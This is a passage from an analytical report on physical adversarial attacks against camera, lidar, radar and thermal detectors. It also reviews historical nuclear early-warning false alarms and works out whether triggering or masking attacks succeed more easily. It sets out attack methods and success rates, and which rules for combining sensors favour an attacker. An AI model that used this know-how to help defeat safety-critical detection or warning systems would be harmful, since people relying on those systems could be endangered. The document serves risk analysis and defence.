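An attack on the camera alone can make the model miss a real object or detect one that isn't there, because the model relies mostly on camera data. The radar protects the system only to the extent that radar data influence the model's output.

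Separate sensors can also fail together by accident. Zhang and colleagues discuss an Uber test car that killed a woman walking with her bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, and two of the three failed to recognise her. A majority vote among the sensors would have been wrong even with no attacker. The researchers recommend that a system keep a running record of the objects around it and match each new detection to that record.

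### One object against a camera and a lidar

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked models from two open-source driving systems that process camera and lidar data separately and combine the results by fixed rules. They changed the shape of everyday objects, which alters both the camera's image and the lidar's distance measurements. A sticker changes only an object's colour, so it hardly affects a lidar. The attack was white-box, and it counted as a success only if the camera model and the lidar model both missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their results could have detected it.

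The researchers digitally added the objects to 100 real road scenes. The attack worked every time with altered traffic cones and benches, and 91 to 97 percent of the time with altered toy cars. Random changes to the cone, similar in size to the designed ones, worked only 8 percent of the time. Toy cars designed for one pair of models still worked about 75 percent of the time on other pairs.

The physical evidence is more limited. The team 3D-printed an altered cone at less than a sixth of full size and placed it at 20 positions on a miniature road, in front of a real camera and a real lidar. Both models missed it at 18 positions, whereas the system missed an ordinary cone at one. With a different lidar model, both models missed the altered cone at 17 positions, but that system also missed the ordinary cone at four. A full-size road test used only the lidar because the team later lost access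 to the car. In that test, the lidar model missed an altered cube in 107 of 108 frames.

In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer pair of detectors, again with objects added by computer. One detector used only a camera, and the other merged camera and lidar data. A program generated objects that looked like pedestrians, submitted them to both detectors and used the scores to improve the objects. It needed no knowledge of the detectors' internals, but it could make up to 800 trial submissions for each object.

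| Objects designed to fool | Missed by the camera detector | Missed by the merged detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary objects) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| The camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| The merged detector only | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

The second row supports RAND's argument. Objects designed to fool the camera detector hardly affected the merged one, which missed them 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for ordinary objects. But the protection disappeared when the attacker took the merged detector into account in designing the objects. Objects designed to fool both detectors also transferred fairly well, fooling both 54 percent of the time when the researchers substituted a different camera detector and 66 percent when they substituted a different merged one.

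In the same study, the method of Cao and colleagues fooled both detectors only 21 percent of the time, compared with at least 91 percent in the original experiment. Li and colleagues caution that the methods in their study are not directly comparable, because some assume a different kind of attacker. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as a general success rate.

Researchers have since extended the idea to more sensors and longer observation. Khan and colleagues cite work in which objects interfered with a camera, a lidar and a radar at once. *AdvMTO* (2026) describes an object meant to stay hidden over successive frames from a system that merges camera and lidar data. Each new frame would otherwise give the system another chance to detect the object.

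### Visible and thermal cameras

To fool a visible-light camera and a thermal camera together, an attack has to change both how an object looks and how warm it appears. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to hide a person with patches of white insulating material, which look pale to the visible-light camera and cold to the thermal camera. Because both cameras record the patches' outline, they used a program to calculate that outline from the detectors' scores. Each camera had its own detector, and the attack succeeded only if both detectors missed the person.

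In digital tests on 120 pairs of images, the patches succeeded 73 percent of the time against one type of detector and 69 percent against another. Circles, squares and other simple shapes succeeded 5 percent of the time on average. When a person wore physical patches indoors, facing the cameras from 4 metres away, the success rate was 73.5 percent. It fell to 57 percent outdoors and to 46.5 percent when the cameras viewed the person from 30 degrees to one side.

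Three of the same researchers had earlier designed insulating patches to fool only a thermal detector, and those patches succeeded 95 percent of the time at 4 metres. Having to fool a second sensor probably made the attack harder, but far from impossible.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, compared merged and separate designs more directly. They made shirts and trousers from printed fabric, which affects the visible camera, and patches of aluminium film, which affect the thermal one. They recorded 5,220 pairs of images of five volunteers wearing the clothes indoors and outdoors, from all angles and at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

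| Detector | Missed people in the adversarial clothes | Missed people in ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged at the start | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Merged midway | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| Merged at the end | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Separate, visible camera | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| Separate, thermal camera | 64.4% | 11.6% |

Clothes with a random pattern had about the same effect as ordinary ones, so the calculated pattern caused nearly all of the effect. The attack fooled the merged detectors more often than it fooled either separate one. The two separate detectors missed the same person at most 61.2 percent of the time, and possibly much less often. This favours using a separate detector for each camera, at least if a detection by either camera is enough to raise a report. But the separate detectors were of a different and newer type, which may explain some of the difference.

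The transfer results suggest that the choice of detectors matters at least as much as how a system combines them. In digital tests, patterns designed on merged detectors succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against one pair of separate detectors, but 49 to 92 percent of the time against another pair. A pattern designed on several kinds of system at once succeeded 76 to 99 percent of the time against four systems that the researchers had not used to design it.

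### Attacks on one sensor of a merged system

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. The disturbances were fairly crude, such as blurring the image or deleting radar measurements, and were not calculated to exploit a particular model.

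Strong motion blur lowered the average precision of both object detectors by about 25 percent. Deleting 70 percent of the radar measurements lowered it by about 3 percent. Adding one false radar measurement for every two real ones lowered it by 2 percent for one detector and 7 percent for the other. The distance models were more sensitive, and blur multiplied the average error of one of them by about five.

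Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the models' design. A camera provides much more detail than a car's radar, so the models typically find possible objects in the image first and then look for matching radar measurements. They discard most false radar measurements because nothing in the image corresponds to them. This protects against fake radar objects but leaves the system exposed to attacks on the camera.

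An attacker may also get around the matching step. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Hallyburton and colleagues sent false signals to a lidar and left the camera alone. The attack worked against all eight algorithms tested, some of which combined lidar with a camera. According to Khan and colleagues, the false signals were consistent with what the camera recorded, which made them harder to detect.

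Detectors that merge visible and infrared images rely on an object appearing in the same place in both, which an attacker can exploit. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, combined a camouflaged patch with a slight shift of the object in the infrared image. Against one such detector, the attack succeeded 57 to 66 percent of the time on four sets of images, compared with 24 to 55 percent for an earlier attack that left the images aligned. The shift was purely digital. In a real scene, a difference in timing between the cameras could cause a similar shift, but an attacker wouldn't normally control the timing.

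Almost all of these experiments hid objects. The exceptions include a simulation in which Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals. They report that the merged system detected "phantom" objects with high confidence. The simulation shows that an attack on two sensors can trigger false detections in principle, but not that anyone could carry it out on a road.

### Sensors that see different parts of a flight

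The physical attacks on two sensors work because both sensors view the same surface from nearly the same place at the same time. A dent in a traffic cone changes both the camera image and the lidar measurements, and an insulating patch has the same outline in visible and thermal images. The people and objects were also only a few metres to a few tens of metres from the sensors.

A warning satellite and a warning radar have much less in common, since the satellite detects the hot plume and the radar detects the cold missile minutes later. Altering the plume does not change the later echo, and changing the missile's shape enough to affect its echo would probably have little effect on the plume as seen from orbit. An opponent would need two different deceptions, minutes apart and consistent with a single trajectory, to make both sensors report a launch that never happened. None of the experiments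 above attempted anything like this, so their success rates are little guide to how often it would work.

The separation is incomplete because a country that builds a missile designs both its engines and its body and could try to alter both. The software can also undo some of the benefit if one learned model merges the satellite and radar data and relies mainly on the satellite. False infrared evidence might then be enough to produce a confident classification, as false camera evidence was in the invented example.

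### Chinese research on fused missile recognition

China has built both infrared warning satellites and large warning radars, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two types of sensor. In their April 2026 article, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom judge that China probably doesn't follow this practice, partly because Chinese military researchers favour combining sensor data into a single verdict.

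In one cited study, people associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. Two other studies, from 2017 and 2018, used learned models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into a single output. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

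Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and can keep a system working if a sensor fails. Richter and Tom argue that dual phenomenology gives up some of these advantages in return for a second, distinct way of identifying an attack. People at the command centre then have to know which sensor detected what, and a fused verdict can make that hard to trace. In the invented example, a merged score of 0.74 could mean fairly strong evidence from both sensors, or strong evidence from the camera and almost none from the radar. Richter and Tom worry that operators with only minutes to act may rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of checking whether two independent systems agree.

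Richter and Tom also state that fusion does not prove that dual phenomenology is absent. A command centre could use a fused verdict as advice and still require separate confirmation from the satellites and the radars. They list possible signs of such a safeguard, including separate assessments for each type of sensor and more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. They found few of these signs in Chinese journals or public debate. This is weak evidence that the safeguard is absent, because China keeps its warning procedures secret, and research papers show what engineers are interested in rather than what the military has put into service.

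## False alarms and missed launches on record

Warning systems have raised false alarms since their first week in service, without anyone trying to cause them. Some began when software or a person mistook a sensor's reading of sunlight, the moon or a harmless rocket for an attack. These alarms are relevant to adversarial examples because the sensor measured a real signal that was then misclassified. Others began in equipment that stores or transmits results, where no classifier was at fault.

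### How often harmless events need checking

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives unusually detailed figures. Satellites at the time compared their detections with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. When a detection needed checking, duty officers at four command centres held a conference call.

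There were 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. Routine calls averaged nearly seven a day over the 18 months. Every routine call followed either a real physical detection or a change in the sensors' position or settings.

Only four events in this period led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the highest level, which brings in the president.

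| Date | Cause | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile launch | Misjudged sensor data |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached the live displays | Data handling |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four real Soviet training launches produced an unusual projection of the area under threat | Misjudged sensor data |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip altered messages between command centres | Data handling |

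The October alarm is less well known than the two data-handling errors, but it more closely resembles what a triggering attack would try to achieve. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon phoned William Odom, a White House military aide, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later said he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes before it struck.

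### The moon and other radar echoes

The radar at Thule, in Greenland, began operating at the start of October 1960. On 5 October the rising moon set off its highest alarm level at NORAD. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an internal military history, the staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impacts. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, far too slow for a missile.

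A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. It matched these late echoes to recent pulses, so the moon seemed only as far away as a missile. Engineers fixed the problem by keeping the moon's echoes out of the computer.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes signals indicating a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, though he acknowledges that sources disagree about how the staff reacted. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent and bombers waiting on runways. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper story published a little over a year after the event, says the radar indicated a single missile.

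The official histories support the calmer version. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a secret study that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues completed in 1975, agrees with the Air Defense Command that the radar raised an alarm but predicted no impact points. It adds that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, also treated the alarm as false. Neither account mentions a massive attack or a 99.9 percent certainty.

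Electrical interference then caused more false alarms. It came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment that technicians used to maintain the receivers. Later, satellites and their fragments began to trigger alarms at Thule and at a second radar in Alaska. Engineers had a remedy in place for each of these problems by July 1961, but in 1979 a similar object, the falling rocket body, still caused a false alarm at a different radar.

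The remedies show that engineers can reduce false alarms without raising the overall threshold if they know the source and can recognise it. However, each remedy makes the system ignore a kind of signal, so it might not report a real missile that produced a similar one.

### Sunlight on clouds

The best-known false alarm from a satellite was in the Soviet Union in September 1983. The warning computer reported five US missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight on clouds for their plumes. In the usual story, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a nuclear war by not reporting an attack. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), for example, write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that retaliation would have been "almost certain".

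Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes much of this in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022). The computer sent its alarms up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have stopped this one by keeping quiet. He called the next command centre and insisted that the alarm was false. At least three higher levels would then have assessed the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. Even if none had, the most they could have done was issue a preliminary command to prepare the forces, because Soviet plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch. Podvig still credits Petrov with a courageous and correct decision, and points out that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

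According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the satellite system was new and relatively untested. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

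The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 resembles an adversarial example more than any other case on record. The sensor measured real light, and an algorithm classified it as a launch. Podvig writes that the designers were proud that computers rather than people made this assessment. The case also shows why repeated detections can mislead. If the same sunlight caused all five reported launches, the last four added very little evidence to the first.

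Li, Yan and colleagues write in *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology* (2020) that false alarms seriously reduce the effectiveness of infrared warning satellites. Most of the team belonged to the Chinese military or its Air Force Early Warning Academy. According to Richter and Tom, the review examines the causes of these false alarms and proposes several technical ways to suppress them.

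In an earlier study from the same academy, *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources*, Li, Song and colleagues (2019) examined sources in space rather than on the ground. They aimed to describe the radiation from these sources well enough for engineers to develop ways of identifying them. Another Chinese team proposed combining several scans of the area where a target should appear next, which would reject a flash that doesn't move like a missile. These studies show that natural false alarms still concern designers of such satellites, more than 30 years after the Soviet case.

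### Real rockets and aircraft

Some false alarms start with a real object that is misidentified. On 25 January 1995, a Russian warning radar detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. By the usual account, the radar crew could not at first rule out a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. Within minutes, Russian officers could tell from the rocket's path that it was not heading for Russia, and they ended the alarm.

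President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. His remark shows that the alert reached him but not that anyone recommended a strike, though many retellings conclude that Russia nearly launched its missiles.

Shorter-range systems leave less time to correct such a mistake. Messmer points out that the US Patriot air and missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although people were supervising it.

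### Simulated attacks and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow moved to the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

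*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report on the incident from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD noticed inconsistencies within about a minute. The displays showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

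Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch. Brown, who had an interest in reassuring Carter, told him that nobody had ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Both accounts could be true if the crews received the warning but no order.

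The alarms of June 1980 came from a communications device. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig pieces together the events of 3 June from several official accounts, which disagree on some details:

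| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
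| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the command centres concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different centres were receiving different numbers. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

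Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected the alarm after three and a half minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The chip may not fully explain the false displays. Podvig notes that random twos don't account for the six missiles displayed on 6 June or the 9,000 displayed during a brief fault on 28 May.

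Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the error before anyone did anything irreversible. Podvig is more critical, because the officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack. He sees no good reason for calling the threat assessment conference.

NORAD then changed the format of its test message and added a display of what it was sending to the other centres. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. GAO testified in 1985 that the repairs, including better test procedures and facilities, had cost more than $16 million.

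No classifier misjudged a signal in the 1979 or 1980 fault, so neither is evidence about adversarial examples, but both show how people behave when a display and the sensors disagree. The officers could phone NORAD and ask what its sensors had detected. Podvig warns that such a call might not help if the display came from an AI system that NORAD's own staff didn't understand.

### Missed launches

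Misses are harder to document than false alarms. A false alarm becomes obvious when no missile lands, but a missed test launch may go unnoticed unless another sensor detects it. Governments also have good reason to keep such failures secret. Even the record of false alarms is incomplete, because NORAD kept no count of false messages from faulty equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen estimated two or three a year.

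Wainstein and colleagues give one of the few public figures for missed launches. In the 1960s, the United States placed radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China and bounced signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere. A rising missile disturbed the signals. During trials in 1966 and 1967, before entering regular service in 1968, the system missed 12 of 210 Soviet test launches of intercontinental missiles, or about 6 percent. Some or all of these misses may have resulted from weak signals rather than classification errors.

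Gaps in sensor coverage would also cause missed launches, even if an opponent used no adversarial examples. According to the same study, missiles on low or orbital paths could bypass the early US warning radars. In 2002, Podvig concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Russian system could probably detect a massive attack but was not reliable for individual launches. Russia has since launched new satellites, but post titles in his site's *Blog archive* suggest that it was down to three by March 2025 and that the satellite network was in poor shape that December.

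### From accidents to deliberate attacks

None of these errors involved an adversarial example, because nobody was trying to fool a classifier. Some came from the sunlight, the moon or the falling rocket body, and the faults of 1979 and 1980 were accidents.

The sensor errors still fill part of a gap in the laboratory evidence. None of the infrared attacks made a detector report an object in an empty scene, but the moon and sunlit clouds caused working warning systems to report false launches at full operational distance. These errors do not show whether a person could produce such a signal on purpose, since nobody controls the moon or the angle of the sun, and an artificial source would have to be strong enough to affect the sensor from the same distance.

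The moon and the clouds also produced no supporting evidence. An attacker, however, would know what the crew expected to see and could try to supply it, though deceiving two kinds of sensor would be difficult.

Engineers were able to study and remove many natural causes of false alarms because those causes recurred, but an attacker might use an altered input only once. The record is even less informative about attacks that mask a launch, because so few missed launches are documented.

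The designers of the early radars considered deliberate interference. After tests in 1961, the Air Defense Command asked for ten anti-jamming measures, estimated to cost more than $40 million. Wainstein and colleagues accepted that an opponent could feed these radars false signals, but argued that the crew could treat the interference as a sign of attack, so the opponent would lose the advantage of surprise. That argument holds only if the crew notices the interference, but a successful adversarial example would look like an ordinary launch or background.

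Hart and Goldwater raised the related possibility that false data could arrive just before a real attack. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with the attack while still looking for the source of the error. On 3 June 1980, the crews took 32 minutes to close the incident, slightly longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

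## Raising a false alarm versus hiding a launch

An attack that raises a false alarm and one that hides a launch can have very different chances of success against the same warning system. Simple arithmetic can show that much of the difference comes from how the system combines several pieces of evidence into one report.

### Two sensors that may disagree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on either of two sensors works 20 percent of the time, that the outcomes of the two attacks are independent, and that both sensors are always right when nobody interferes.

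If both sensors must agree before the system confirms a launch, a triggering attack has to fool both, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. A masking attack needs only one success. Both attempts fail 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so a real launch loses its confirmation in the other 36 percent. If one sensor is enough, the figures swap. The last row of the table adds a third sensor with the same weakness and takes a majority vote, so either kind of attack has to fool at least two sensors:

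| Rule for confirming a launch | False launch confirmed | Real launch not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 4% | 36% |
| Either sensor is enough | 36% | 4% |
| Two out of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The figures assume that the attack fools each sensor independently. If it always fooled both sensors or neither, every entry would be 20 percent. Experiments on cars show that one object can fool two sensors at once, but a satellite and a radar have much less in common than a car's sensors do.

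Losing confirmation is also less serious than a miss, since US crews can still report a launch that only one type of sensor has detected. With two sensors and these odds, a masking attack hides the launch from both sensors 4 percent of the time. In another 32 percent of cases, one sensor reports a launch and the other does not. A triggering attack produces the same disagreement 32 percent of the time, so even a crew that suspected an attack would have to work out which kind it was.

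### Repeated looks

A sensor that observes the same scene many times gives a masking attack many chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues at RAND made this point about a vehicle under video surveillance, assuming that a patch hides the vehicle in 99 percent of frames and that the camera records 30 frames a second. The patch then fails in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds on average. They argue that this is often enough for well-designed software to track the vehicle. By the same arithmetic, the chance of hiding it for a minute is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million.

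The researchers note that the estimate assumes frames fail independently. That assumption seems optimistic for the defender, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 30 frames in each second succeeded or failed together, the attacker would face only 60 independent trials in a minute and would pass them all 55 percent of the time.

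The estimate also assumes that the software makes use of isolated detections. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) expect a real system to base its decisions on a majority of frames rather than a few. The choice matters a great deal. The next table compares the two rules over one second of video, with independent frames. The masking attack works in 99 percent of frames, and a much weaker triggering attack works in 10 percent:

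| Rule over 30 frames | Masking attack succeeds | Triggering attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | 74% | 96% |
| Most frames must agree | Almost always | Almost never |

Designers have good reason to require more than one detection before raising an alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged one empty frame in 10,000 and every flag counted, a camera recording 30 frames a second would raise about 259 false alarms a day without any attacker. The protection against masking in RAND's estimate therefore comes with more false alarms.

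RAND also recommends processing each image at several sizes with separate models, because a patch rarely works at every size. The same trade-off applies here. If a detection at any size counts, masking becomes harder, but a triggering attack has several models to try and needs to fool only one.

### Cars that remember a sign

Some commercial systems act on a single brief detection. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models with traffic sign recognition. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four kept it in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's position.

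With such a memory, a masking attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a triggering attack has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability *x* at each of *m* independent moments, then

- a masking attack succeeds with probability *x*ᵐ, and
- a triggering attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

The chance of triggering a false alarm can never be lower than the chance of masking a launch, because an attack that succeeds every time also succeeds at least once. With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, masking works 3 percent of the time and triggering works 97 percent of the time.

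The team applied a version of these formulas to printed attacks that it had filmed outdoors. One pair of attacks, for hiding a stop sign and for making a detector report one that isn't there, came from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*. Counted frame by frame, the white-box masking attack worked 87 percent of the time, about three times as often as the triggering attack. Once the calculation included the car's memory, the order reversed:

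| Attacker's knowledge | Hiding a stop sign | Inventing a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer, average of six models | 12.4% | 64.2% |

These results are calculated from recordings and treat the moments as independent. On the cars, the researchers tried only masking attacks. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported average transfer rates of about 52 percent.

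Wang and colleagues suggest that storing signs in memory was a major reason for the low success rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because both successful attacks were against a car that stores signs, and every attack failed against the one car that doesn't.

### Erasing evidence and supplying it

Repeated looks aside, hiding an object means weakening evidence that is already there, whereas inventing one means supplying it from scratch. Eykholt and colleagues tried both on YOLO v2, an earlier relative of the detector in many of the infrared experiments. For the masking attack, they covered a stop sign with a printed poster or put two printed stickers on it, then filmed while approaching from 30 feet (9 metres). For the triggering attack, they put several copies of a patterned sticker on a wall and a cupboard, and filmed from within 10 feet. The transfer column shows how often the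 masking attacks also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design:

| Attack | Place | Frames fooled, YOLO v2 | Frames fooled by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign with a poster | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Hiding a sign with a poster | Outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Hiding a sign with stickers | Indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Hiding a sign with stickers | Outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |
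| Inventing signs with stickers | Indoors | 25–79% | Not tested |

The masking attack did better, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers spent much less time on the triggering attack and designed it for fewer conditions, so they call its results preliminary. The triggering attack was more sensitive to the sticker's size, the surroundings and the camera's movement. The transfer figures may overstate the masking attack's success, since Faster R-CNN's default threshold was 80 percent, and a high threshold makes an object easier to hide.

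Zhao, Zhu and colleagues gave the two attacks more equal treatment, testing both outdoors on a newer version of YOLO, at 5 to 25 metres and from several angles. The masking attack worked better at longer range, succeeding 70 percent of the time at 10 to 15 metres and 89 percent at 20 to 25 metres, averaged over the angles. It also worked better from the side than from straight ahead. The triggering attack worked best up close, succeeding more than 98 percent of the time at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. On a sunny day, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres.

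A distant sign gives the detector little information, so a small disturbance can hide it, whereas a false sign works only if the camera can capture its pattern. But hiding a sign also depends on the camera recording the masking pattern, which it could not do from higher altitudes in the desert drone tests.

### False and missing objects in lidar and radar

Lidar attacks change the sensor's measurements directly, without a printed pattern. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Vulnerable to Road Object Spoofing and Vanishing Attacks*, a university release carried by Newswise, describes a study of nine commercial lidars in which researchers used lasers to make fake objects appear in the sensor data and real ones disappear.

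On newer sensors, removing a real object seems to be physically easier than inserting a false one. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, newer models vary the timing of their laser pulses and give the pulses a recognisable signature. These features make it harder to insert a false object of a chosen shape, since the false signals have to match the sensor's own. The survey also describes a removal attack that doesn't need to match the sensor's timing. Jamming in general takes less precision than imitating a signal, but it is also more conspicuous, at least to someone looking at the raw data.

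Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated both attacks on lidar recordings from real drives. They based the removal attack on success rates that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured on moving vehicles in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Across nine detectors and several attack strengths, the false-car attack succeeded 7 to 54 percent of the time and the removal attack 50 to 100 percent.

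Those ranges don't show that a detector is inherently easier to blind than to deceive. The removal attack deleted at least 90 percent of the measurements in the direction of the car, which left the detector with very little to find. A comparison between detectors says more. The table covers five of them, facing the densest of the false cars in fixed positions and the widest of the removal attacks. The second column gives each detector's score on normal data, where higher is better:

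| Detector | Normal score | Frames used | False car accepted | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| CenterPoint, several frames | 69.1 | 4 | 45% | 59% |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 1 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF | 74.4 | 8 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 74.9 | 32 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that did better on normal data tended to miss fewer cars under attack but to report more false ones. The researchers mainly blame the common practice of copying cars from one recording into another to get more training examples. A detector trained this way learns to treat inserted cars as real. The number of frames a detector uses also seems to matter. DSVT, which uses a single frame, scores almost as well as the multi-frame MSF on normal data, but its results under attack are closer to those of the much weaker single-frame CenterPoint.

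The team then gave another detector a memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied. It missed slightly fewer cars in all six removal tests but accepted more false cars in five of the six tests with added ones. So an improvement that protects against masking can make triggering easier, even if the threshold stays the same. Raising the threshold would not have removed all the false cars either, because for most detectors, at least a fifth of the false cars accepted had confidence scores above 0.7.

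The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a research system that could make car radar detect false objects, miss real ones and show others in the wrong place. It worked from observations of the radar's signal and needed no inside knowledge of the radar.

These experiments don't show which attack is harder in general. Masking did better frame by frame in the first road-sign tests, and triggering did better when a single detection was enough. Estimating the difficulty for a warning system would require knowing its rules for combining frames and sensors, which are secret.

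### One missile or many

Hiding a launch becomes harder as the number of missiles grows. Suppose an attacker can hide any one missile 90 percent of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker would hide all ten missiles in a salvo about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and all the missiles in a salvo of a hundred about once in 38,000 attempts. To have a 90 percent chance of hiding all ten, the attacker would need to hide each one about 99 percent of the time.

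Independence is again doubtful. Ten missiles of the same type with the same alteration, observed by the same classifier, might well all stay hidden or all be visible. If they always did, the chance of hiding all ten would be 90 percent, the same as for one. Small differences in angle, timing and weather would probably put the true figure between 90 percent and the figure that assumes independence.

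The number of launches is less of a problem for an attacker raising a false alarm, because the alarm can still work if some of the fakes fail. If each of ten fake launches independently had a 90 percent chance of appearing, at least five would appear more than 99.9 percent of the time. The attacker may need several, since Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles. A larger false attack might look more plausible, but it would also include more fake launches that could be checked against other sensors.

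### How much to believe an alarm

What an alarm is worth depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. Write *a* for the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* for the chance that the system detects it, and *f* for the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

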